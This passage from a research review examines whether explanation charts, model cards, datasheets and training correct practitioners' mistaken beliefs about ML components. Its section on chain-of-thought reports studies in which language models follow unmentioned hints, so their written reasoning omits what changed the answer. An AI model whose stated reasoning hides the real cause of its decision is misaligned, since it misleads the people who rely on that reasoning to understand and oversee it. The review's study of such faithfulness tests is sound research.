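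| Problem | Found by, out of 11, in Kaur and colleagues | Found by, out of 10, in Baghele |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with the average value | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| The same information in two features | 3 | 2 |
| Numbers grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 | 1 |
| Data possibly too old for use today | 10 | Not tested |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 | 4 |

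In the 2020 study, participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. That average overstates how much the charts helped, because participants didn't need them to doubt a model trained on 1994 data or to see that 20 misclassified cases are too few to learn much from. The first four problems in the table were faults in the data itself, and participants found those only 11 times out of a possible 44.

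Some participants saw the spike and rationalized it. One didn't know why age 38 mattered so much but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that the result matched SHAP's, and concluded that there was no problem. But the test used the same altered data, so it was almost certain to agree. This participant also reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", a kind of belief that people pick up from one another. Two others instead made little use of the tool because it explained less than they expected.

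Everyone in this part of the study used a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts made people more or less careful. The results at ING suggest that overconfidence isn't inevitable. Nine of the ten participants there noticed the spike, and one wanted to remove the affected records and refit the model. On average, they rated their likelihood of deploying the model at 2.85 out of 7. They may have been more careful because they worked at a bank and the data was about credit, or because they were talking through their answers with a researcher.

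### Charts with the labels rearranged

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half, chosen at random, saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most, and vice versa.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the charts. But they rated the model just as ready for deployment as the other participants did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale. Many relied on their experience with similar models, and some made up a story to fit the chart. One participant with a rearranged chart decided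 that having a college education, working full time, being married and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

The survey also asked participants to describe each chart's axes, one of which showed a feature's contribution to the model's score. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% described that axis accurately, and about half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the contribution for the model's prediction or the correct label. This resembles reading a cosine as a probability, except that here the misread number came from a tool meant to prevent misreadings. Many of the other participants repeated the axis title, which may show haste more than ignorance.

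Participants who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings, as did those with more experience. These results come from exploratory analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. They matter because charts are often shown to people who didn't make them. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners and found that explanations also help build trust between colleagues. Some survey participants planned to use the charts to convince a customer, who would probably be even less able to spot a fault.

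### Faster answers, but fewer correct ones

A later experiment added the missing control group. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. The control group had a model with no built-in explanations, though hints pointed them to code and other aids. Two groups had static charts from either a GAM or SHAP. The other two had interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let users change a case and see how the prediction changes. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the income data and the model.

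| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Effort reported (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

People with static charts finished in about a fifth of the time but were about 17 percentage points less accurate, which the paper describes as "17% less accurate".

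Kaur and colleagues attribute the difference to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. In one question, participants saw each feature's contribution for one person and had to say what the model had predicted. The correct method was to add up the contributions, and the positive ones outweighed the negative ones. A tempting wrong answer relied on a single large negative bar. Someone who knows that the contributions add up can still choose that answer if they only glance at the chart.

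Users of the interactive tools were no more accurate than users of static charts, reported more effort, and needed about as many hints as the control group. One user called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people think more carefully.

### Accurate beliefs and doubt

Participants with a more accurate mental model of the tool were only slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart. The researchers measured these mental models by asking participants to pick out from a list what their setup could do. Scores on this test had a correlation of −0.27 with this kind of error, so differences in mental models accounted for about 7% of the variation in it. Participants with more experience of such tools were also only slightly less likely to make this kind of error.

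People who scored higher tended to be less confident in their answers and in the setup, more likely to suspect errors in the data, and more reluctant to use the model for real decisions. These correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.30 in absolute value. They pool all five groups, so they may partly reflect the control group, which was more accurate and more cautious. Careful work may also cause doubt, since someone who has spent 20 minutes with faulty data has had more time to find reasons to worry.

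If the 2024 finding holds more widely, teaching an integrator what a tool does won't be enough when the product lets them accept its output at a glance. But the measure of mental models was fairly shallow. Someone can know that SHAP ranks features without knowing what its scores mean, and the 2020 survey found that people who read the charts well were less willing to deploy the model. So the 2024 result is weak evidence against the value of deeper understanding.

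The comparison with the control group has weaknesses too. Some of the wrong answers were meant to tempt people looking at charts, and the control group saw some of those charts only if they opened a hint. Control participants also had to read documentation and write code, which took time but may have made them look harder at the data. Participants were recruited through social media, messaging groups and mailing lists, rated their own experience, and were paid $25 however well they did. A team about to deploy its own product would have more at stake and more than a few minutes, although a deadline might make it hurry.

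Both studies by Kaur's teams used a public dataset common in machine learning exercises. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations in more realistic conditions, with 37 participants who included professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 case reviews, some of real transactions, deciding whether each case was risky with or without a SHAP chart. None of the eight versions of SHAP reliably changed their accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection vendor that would presumably have welcomed a better result. The participants were reviewing cases, not building the system. Still, the study suggests that the drop in accuracy in the 2024 experiment may be specific to its task, while the extra confidence may be more general.

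### Explanations by chat

Some studies have found that changing how people access explanations helps. In *TalkToModel* (2022), users typed questions about a diabetes classifier, and the software ran the right calculation and reported the result. The 13 participants with graduate-level training in machine learning correctly answered all the questions they completed by chat, compared with 62.5% of those they completed using a dashboard of charts. They also completed more questions by chat, and if unanswered questions are counted as wrong, they got about 94% right by chat and 46% with the dashboard. Across these participants and a larger group of healthcare workers, the median answer took 76 seconds by chat and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

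The questions were about facts that the software could look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, so the study shows that chat helps people find the right output. It had no planted faults and no group without a tool, so it can't show whether chat helps people notice that a model is wrong. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) reports a similar comparison with three experts, who were right 100% of the time by chat and 93% with a dashboard, a difference of one answer at five questions each.

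A chat interface can help practitioners understand a prediction but also confuse them about which model made it. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked five people with healthcare backgrounds to use a chat assistant and a dashboard that explained the same heart disease classifier. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly using the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five wrongly named the feature that mattered most across all patients. But when asked which model made the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the chat instead of the classifier.

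That is a direct case of someone mistaking a generative model for a classifier, but it involved only one person, and nobody in the study was a machine learning specialist. The dashboard users had a question about the data instead, so the study can't show whether the chat made this mistake more likely. The language model only chose which calculations to run and described what it was about to do. Ordinary software then displayed the results without sending them back to the language model. This prevented the language model from misreporting a result, but a user who didn't know how the work was divided could still credit the wrong component with the prediction.

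### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can also appear to explain themselves. Many write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on such reasoning, warns that these steps lead users to assume they are seeing how the model reached its answer. However, the steps are generated text, like the answer. They can affect the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that don't appear in the steps.

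Researchers add a hint to a request to test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its answer. Suppose the shop's assistant says that a customer cannot return a coat. The integrator repeats the request with a note that the manager thinks the return should go ahead, and the assistant approves it. If this happens consistently and the written reasoning cites only the returns policy, the reasoning has left out what changed the decision. Studies summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. In other cases, a model's answer was fixed long before it finished writing out its reasoning.

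Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, including planting an error in one of the steps, replacing the steps with meaningless tokens, and asking for an answer with no reasoning. If the answer stays the same each time, it probably didn't depend on the text, though the reasons given there might still be good ones.

According to *Lie to Me* (2026), how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects its real process depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it, so the steps of a long calculation are probably better evidence than the reasons given for a simple yes or no. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* says the evidence of unfaithful reasoning is especially strong for larger models, whereas *Does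 Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* says larger models are generally more faithful. An integrator therefore can't assume that upgrading to a larger model will make the reasoning more faithful.

A limited search found no study of how many developers treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. O'Brien and colleagues listed a similar belief about models' explanations of their own code but did not measure how common it is. *Position* (2026) notes growing interest in using written reasoning to interpret and monitor models. People can use written reasoning this way without holding a false belief if they treat it as evidence that may be incomplete.

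Practitioners can also check a model's stated reasoning. *Position* describes a test in which they change the factor given as decisive and see whether the answer changes to match. If the shop's assistant writes that it refused a refund because the order was 40 days old, the integrator can change the age to ten days and leave everything else the same. If the assistant still refuses, the order's age was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one.

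## Does better documentation correct the beliefs?

An explanation tool shows practitioners what a model did with particular inputs. Documentation can reach them earlier, while they are still choosing a component or deciding how to use it. The two best-known formats are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Either can correct a mistaken belief only if its writer includes the right facts and the practitioner reads them.

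### What datasheets and model cards ask for

Gebru and colleagues based datasheets on the documents that come with electronic parts. The questions in a datasheet cover seven stages of a dataset's life, from the reason for creating it to its maintenance, as Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They include whether any information is missing, how many people from each demographic group the data covers, and whether those people consented. The dataset's creators are supposed to answer by hand, because the exercise is also meant to make them think.

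Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which argues that people who want to use a trained model have no way to learn about its systematic errors before they deploy it. The cards' intended readers include software developers who build products around a model's predictions. A card covers the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, how they tested it, any decision threshold they chose and why, and its known limitations.

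Several of these items could correct mistakes like those in the earlier examples. The pairings below are inferences from what each item calls for, not study results.

| Item | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|
| Intended and out-of-scope uses (model card) | A matcher that works well for search can also decide whether two messages ask for the same thing |
| Decision threshold and the reason for it (model card) | The default threshold suits every use |
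| Test data and results (model card) | A detector will be as accurate on a college's essays as in the vendor's test |
| How the data was collected (datasheet) | Stylish pictures from the web represent the rooms that blind users will photograph |
| How common each label is (datasheet) | A score will mean the same thing where the target is much rarer |

A developer can fill in every item and still not mention that a cosine of 0.93 isn't a probability.

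Studies of documentation can measure four outcomes: whether a document exists, whether people read it, whether their beliefs change, and whether the system they deploy changes. Suppose 100 products are each built on a different component, and 75 of those components come with a card describing their main weakness. Half of the integrators who receive a card read that part, half of those readers lose a mistaken belief, and half of those then change their design. The cards would improve about nine products, while an audit that only counted cards would report 75.

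### How complete published model cards are

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They found a model card for 99.6% of the models and safety-specific fields for 75.2%, but a policy on acceptable uses for only 21.2%. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up another 19.2% of the total. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but integrators won't find it mentioned in the models' cards or licences.

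Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety keywords and counted a card as covering a topic if it mentioned the topic at least once. The most common topics were information security, in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, in 256. They did not check for information that an integrator needs to set a threshold, such as what the score measures. Many safety sections gave only a general warning, for example that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or failures. How much a card covered depended on the model's developer and was almost unrelated to how often the model was downloaded.

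Older audits found fewer cards that covered limitations or risks. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found a section on limitations in 17.4% of them, and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) found that only 14% of the roughly 450,000 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 mentioned risks, and that in 96% of the cards that did, the text was copied from other cards. The 75.2% in the latest audit may reflect real progress among popular models, but the audits counted different things.

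Smaller reviews of the cards' content had similar results. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that they often mentioned limitations and safety tests but rarely described them in depth. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar gap in the documentation of 100 popular datasets, which was strongest on how to use the data and very weak on how the data was produced. People need that information to judge whether a dataset resembles their own cases.

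### Why writers leave things out

Heger and colleagues studied the people who write documentation. They asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. The participants included data scientists, software engineers and project managers.

The participants considered documentation useful, for example when a new colleague was getting started with a dataset. But they thought more about whether the company had approved a dataset than about whether anyone should use it and what might go wrong. They did not connect the documentation questions with preventing harm, which is a main reason researchers recommend such documents. They also had trouble judging what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and when they couldn't answer a question, they usually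 didn't ask anyone else. The data scientists in the shop example knew that "not" barely changed their matcher's score but didn't mention it, and they could have left it out of a long form too.

The participants wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. That would save time and keep the facts up to date, but it would also remove some of the reflection that datasheets are supposed to encourage. Heger and colleagues caution that their study does not evaluate datasheets, because they gave participants every question at once in a Word document, which is not how a company should use datasheets.

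### Boyd's experiment with a datasheet

The most direct test of whether documentation helps engineers notice a problem is a July 2020 experiment in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or training data and had an average of 3.5 years' experience. Twelve were workers, eight were students, two were managers and one was a volunteer.

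Boyd asked them to imagine that a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the project and 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, where they could read that the images came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. The participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, and said what they were thinking as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal problems.

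| | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a problem while working | 7 | 4 |
| First raised one in the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| First raised one after the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it. Three of them opened it, exclaimed at its length and closed it, but came back when they had a question about the data. The person who never opened it was the only one who never raised a problem. Of the seven who raised a problem while working, four were reading the datasheet at the time, and the other three were looking at the photographs or the project description.

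The difference between the groups may be due to chance. Boyd reports no significance test, but the counts allow a simple one. If the datasheet made no difference and the same 11 people would have spoken up anyway, a random division of the 23 participants would put seven or more of those 11 in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The result is encouraging, but a larger experiment could easily fail to repeat it.

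It also doesn't show that the datasheet corrected a false belief. All 12 people without a datasheet eventually named a problem, eight of them only in the interview. Those eight seem to have known about such problems but either not thought of them or thought them irrelevant to the task. Balayn and colleagues saw something similar when a prompt led practitioners to discuss hidden faults in a classifier. If the main obstacle is inattention, a manager who asks "What could go wrong with this data?" might achieve as much as a long document.

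A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One participant took its existence as a sign that others had already discussed some of the concerns, but then read it critically. People who noticed the lack of darker-skinned faces disagreed about how to fix it. Many wanted to collect more photographs, but one planned to darken the skin in existing ones, and another considered this but decided it was "probably not a great idea" because facial features differ too.

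The experiment took place during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may have been quicker than usual to notice bias. Boyd also points out that participants may have noticed a problem without mentioning it. Because they only made plans, the experiment could not show whether the datasheet would have changed a finished product.

### Newer studies that compare documents

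A limited search found no controlled study from 2022 or later that tested practitioners' understanding of a component with and without its documentation. The newer experiments mostly compare one document with another.

Rao and colleagues came closest to testing how documentation affects the choice of a model. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose one model from each of two pairs. One pair were speech recognition models for broadcast subtitles, including a version of Whisper. Participants first chose after reading short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a transcript with invented violent language, along with documentation of the models' risks, and could change their choice. The documentation was the risk sections of the original model cards for one pair, and a report from RiskRAG, the team's own software, for the other. The RiskRAG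 report linked risks to particular uses and suggested remedies.

Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading the RiskRAG reports. They named more risks, for example, and three of the researchers rated their arguments more highly. The improvement was not statistically significant for media professionals. Confidence fell after the reading among developers and media professionals, but the change in confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of document in any of the three groups. The paper nevertheless links a larger fall with RiskRAG to more careful thinking. The time people took to decide also did not differ significantly between the documents.

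Developers changed their choice 82% of the time with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. The researchers had deliberately picked models of similar quality, so switching was neither right nor wrong. Everyone also read about an incident before choosing again, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the story or of being asked to reconsider.

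In an earlier test by the same team, 50 developers compared the two formats, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. The developers rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks and offering clear ways to reduce them, but they did not find its explanations significantly easier to understand or more relevant to their task.

A shorter document may be easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people, including 65 developers, to write emails supporting or opposing two imaginary AI systems, a supermarket checkout that recognised faces and a car park camera that read number plates. Each person used a short card for one system and a full report for the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers' emails scored an average of 3.53 with the card and 2.17 with the report. Developers also finished about a minute and a half sooner with the card. Compliance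 experts and members of the public did better with it too.

The raters did not know which document each email writer had used, but they gave high marks to emails that covered risks, benefits, data and remedies, which the card set out under clear headings. The scores therefore show that people could find and use the information, not that they understood the system correctly. One developer felt that the card was so simple that "there may be something missing". Nobody wrote an email without a document, so the study can't show how much the report helped.

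Other recent work measures what people like. In a pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a restructured card to the original documentation for quick understanding in 93.5% of comparisons. Participants in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reported that interacting with a card helped them understand how the model behaved. People also felt they understood the SHAP charts they misread, so these reports are weak evidence that either design corrects a belief.

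### Downloads after a model gets a card

One experiment looked at behaviour outside the laboratory. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. Liang and colleagues compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Their estimate of the effect is

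$$\beta_3=(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ is the average for the 42 models and $C$ the average for the other 92, both relative to each model's earlier downloads. Subtracting the second difference removes changes that affected all the models, such as a busy week on the site. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately by this measure.

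More downloads probably mean that someone noticed the cards, but they don't necessarily mean safer use. A card that corrected a mistaken belief might even reduce downloads, because some readers would learn that the model didn't suit their purpose.

### Amazon's advice on thresholds for police

A dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service, shows how a deployed system can make good advice irrelevant. In July 2018, the ACLU used the service to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that it recommended 99% for police work.

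Amazon had named the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon as a customer. In January 2019, the office told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. The Washington Post later reported that the office's deputies received five possible matches for every search, even when the confidence scores were low, and did not see the scores.

A threshold affects a search only if the software removes matches that score below it, or if a person sees the scores and rejects those matches. Even a deputy who understood Amazon's advice could not have followed it on that screen. Whoever designed the search tool could have removed weak matches or at least displayed the scores. Amazon could also have made customers choose a threshold before their first search, or set a stricter default for police.

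The office may have understood the scores. A 99% threshold might have hidden the right person when the picture was blurry, and the office could reasonably have preferred to give deputies five leads to investigate. Amazon said that police mostly used the service to narrow down candidates for people to review. The episode shows that a company can publish a recommendation, and name a customer as an example, without the recommendation changing that customer's system. It involved one customer and no comparison group, so it can't show how often police ignored the advice.

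### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The European Union (EU) has turned some of this advice into a legal duty. Article 13 of its AI Act, as published in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to provide instructions that are clear and comprehensible to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and how the supplier measured it
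- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks
- where appropriate, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it properly
- the arrangements for human oversight

Article 26 then requires deployers to take steps to ensure they follow the instructions. If a supplier's instructions required a 99% threshold for a high-risk face search, a police force could not simply leave the threshold out. The Act therefore covers how a system is deployed as well as how it is documented, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether deployers understand the instructions.

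These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including certain uses in biometrics, education and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate will apply from 2 August 2028.

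Many misdeployments would fall outside these rules anyway. For example, an online shop's matcher for cancellation requests would probably not count as high-risk, even if the shop misused it badly. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have separately been required to give integrators documentation that helps them understand a model's capabilities and limitations. But the Act exempts many open-source models, and for those, integrators often have only a public model card.

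### Interventions and the four outcomes

| Intervention | Does the document exist? | Did people read it? | Did beliefs change? | Did the deployed system change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model cards, in the audit by Chae and colleagues | Yes, for 99.6% of 500 popular models | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Datasheet in Boyd's experiment | Supplied by the researcher | 10 of 11 read at least part | Unclear: 7 of 11 raised a problem unprompted, against 4 of 12 without it | Not measured |
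| New cards for 42 models, in Liang and colleagues | Supplied by the researchers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, though downloads rose moderately |
| RiskRAG reports, in Rao and colleagues | Supplied by the researchers | Assigned as part of the task | Better explanations from developers and designers, but no significant difference in confidence from ordinary cards | Not measured; choices were hypothetical |
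| Short card in place of a full report, in Bogucka and colleagues | Supplied by the researchers | Assigned as part of the task | Better emails, but no test of understanding | Not measured |
| Amazon's advice to police on thresholds | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Not at the one sheriff's office described |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Too early to know | Too early to know | Deployers will have to follow them |

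## Does training correct the beliefs?

Documentation gives every reader the same facts, whatever they already believe, but a teacher can find out what a learner believes and then set a task in which that belief leads to the wrong answer.

Research on teaching suggests that students can often repeat a correct explanation in an exam and still fall back on their old idea when they meet a problem outside class. According to one long-standing account, called conceptual change, people give up an idea only when they become dissatisfied with it and have a replacement that they understand, believe and can use. Teachers therefore often ask students to predict the outcome of an experiment, watch what happens, and explain any difference. Predicting first stops students from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result.

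A better understanding may also fade within months, as it did for Bill in Kempton's thermostat study, and a test at the end of a lesson would not detect the loss.

### An exercise for similarity thresholds

In an invented exercise, an instructor gives an integrator the shop's stored request, "Please cancel my order", and the crude embedding with one entry per word. The integrator sees the first two messages in the table, without their scores, and predicts what the software will do if it cancels an order whenever a message scores above 0.8.

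| Message | Should the shop cancel? | Cosine with the stored request |
|---|---|---|
| "Please cancel my order now" | Yes | 0.89 |
| "Please do not cancel my order" | No | 0.82 |
| "Please cancel the order I placed yesterday" | Yes | 0.57 |

The integrator calculates the scores and finds that the software cancels both orders. An obvious fix is to raise the threshold to 0.85, which gives the right result for both messages. The instructor then adds the third message. Accepting it requires a threshold below 0.57, which would let the second message through again. The integrator has to explain why no threshold works and propose another design, such as asking customers to confirm. They then repeat the exercise with their own product's encoder, which will give different scores.

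The exercise should also include a task that the matcher does well, such as finding the help page on cancellations, or the integrator may conclude that similarity scores are useless. A few weeks later, the instructor could set a different problem, such as removing duplicate medical instructions, where someone who has only learned to watch for the word "not" will probably miss a changed dose.

### What universities teach software engineers

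Many software engineers may never do an exercise like this at university. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) looked for gaps in what undergraduates learn. Their definition of a software engineer includes people who integrate a model into a larger system without training it themselves.

They collected topics from 36 research papers and 11 practitioner sources and compared them with the required courses at five universities. After removing topics that the courses consistently covered, such as general programming, they had 61 topics in five categories: mathematics, data structures and algorithms, computing platforms, the development and operation of models, and uses of machine learning in software engineering. In summer 2025, 36 instructors from 36 universities marked which topics their required courses covered to the expected depth and which of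 the others those courses should cover.

More than half of the instructors said their courses covered basic probability and evaluation metrics such as precision. Fewer than a quarter said they covered monitoring and debugging models, or quality attributes specific to machine learning, although most wanted students to learn both topics. Prompt engineering also had low coverage but strong support.

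None of the 61 topics mentions embeddings, cosine similarity, thresholds, calibration or prompt injection. The closest are distance measures and KD-trees, a data structure that speeds up searches for nearby items. The security topic covers using machine learning to find and defend against weaknesses in software, not protecting a model from attack. Instructors may still teach calibration along with evaluation metrics, or cosine similarity along with distances. But a student could study every listed topic without learning that a matcher's score of 0.93 isn't a probability.

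The coverage figures may be too high because they come from instructors' own reports, and Kahani and Jaskolka's review of the subject describes evaluation metrics as often missing or taught superficially. Kahani and Jaskolka also recruited instructors through LinkedIn and X, which may have attracted people already interested in machine learning. Instructors said that few colleagues knew both fields, that degree programmes were already full, and that meaningful curriculum changes could take years. Employers who want integrators to understand these components soon will therefore have to train them at work.

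### Tests before and after training

A limited search found no study that tested developers' beliefs about matchers, classifiers or generative models before and after training. Of the studies found, *Prompt Coach* (2026) had the most relevant participants, 15 professional developers. They wrote prompts for coding tasks, learned from an AI tutor, and then wrote prompts for three more tasks without it. The study compared the quality of their prompts before and after the tutoring, but it had no control group, so practice alone could account for some of any improvement. A developer can also learn to write a clear prompt while still believing that the model will always follow it.

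The search also found no before-and-after test of training on prompt injection. In a 2021 study of security training, *CyberSecurity Challenges*, industrial developers played games about secure coding. About 80% of those who rated the defensive exercises agreed that they had learned new techniques and principles. The study collected their opinions but did not check whether their later code was safer.

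*A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts* (2020) tested designers as well as asking for their opinions. The 21 participants defined machine learning before and after one session with a game, and researchers scored the definitions from 0 to 4. The average score rose from 1.61 to 2.26. Participants also became more confident in their understanding, but the paper notes that they knew the game was meant to teach them and may have answered accordingly. A better definition does not show that a designer would choose a component more carefully.

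The clearest evidence of a changed belief comes from students. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, students trained a small model. After the lesson, mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10 across 162 pairs of answers, and the share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. But training data is an obvious thing to mention after a lesson about training a model, and the students did not have to decide how to use a model.

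In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who role-played a language model's training rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the drop can't be attributed to the role-play. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of judgement. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), computer science students' self-reported AI literacy was unrelated to how they relied on AI advice.

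*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour. Two days after a two-hour workshop, middle-school students used a language model on science problems. One part of the test checked whether they noticed that a prompt lacked information the task required. The trained students regulated their use of the model better than the others. However, class schedules determined who attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. The study did not measure whether the benefit lasted beyond two days.

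Longer teaching can raise test scores too. *Integrating machine learning concepts into undergraduate classes* (2022) reports the results of quizzes that students took at the beginning and end of a semester. Scores improved in every area the classes covered, and workshops raised them more than ordinary lessons did. The quizzes included principal component analysis, which students in Delft often described wrongly. However, the quizzes tested knowledge of concepts, not decisions about a product.

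### Trained doctors and wrong advice

A randomised trial of doctors is sometimes cited as proof that training fails. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The group offered suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors scored significantly lower than the group offered error-free ones. About 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions.

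The course was relevant to the task. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). Patel, a physician who writes a healthcare newsletter, concluded from the trial that AI literacy training "doesn't prevent automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Patel thinks the solution is better system design rather than better education.

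The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Write $T$ for the average score of trained doctors and $U$ for that of untrained doctors. The protection that training gives is

$$(U_{\text{correct}}-U_{\text{flawed}})-(T_{\text{correct}}-T_{\text{flawed}}),$$

where the subscripts indicate whether the advice was correct or flawed. The trial measured only the second bracket. Suppose flawed advice lowered the trained doctors' scores by 10 points. If it would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, the course prevented more than half of the loss. If untrained doctors would also have lost 10 points, it prevented none.

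The gap between the groups may also overstate the harm, since error-free suggestions could have raised the other group's scores. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no AI advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, is also limited as a test of training because all 60 participants received training before the researchers divided them into groups.

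*Misplaced Trust* (2020) provides better evidence that knowledge alone is not enough. People followed incorrect machine learning recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. This happened at all five levels of expertise in the study. But the study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, without training anyone, so it could not show what a good course would change.

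### Face comparison courses

Police forces, passport offices and border agencies had run face comparison courses for decades before anyone tested the modern ones. When Towler, Kemp and colleagues wrote *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), the only published evaluation was a 1970s study in which three days of training had not improved police officers' accuracy. They reviewed 11 current or recent courses and tested four, comparing each group's improvement with that of people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

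| Course | People trained | Comparison group | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour each | 60 psychology students | 30 students who took a workplace safety course | None on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 online workers who took a conflict resolution course | None on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 officers and civilian staff of a UK police service | 20 students who took training already shown not to work | Small gains on two tests, none on pictures like those in real cases |

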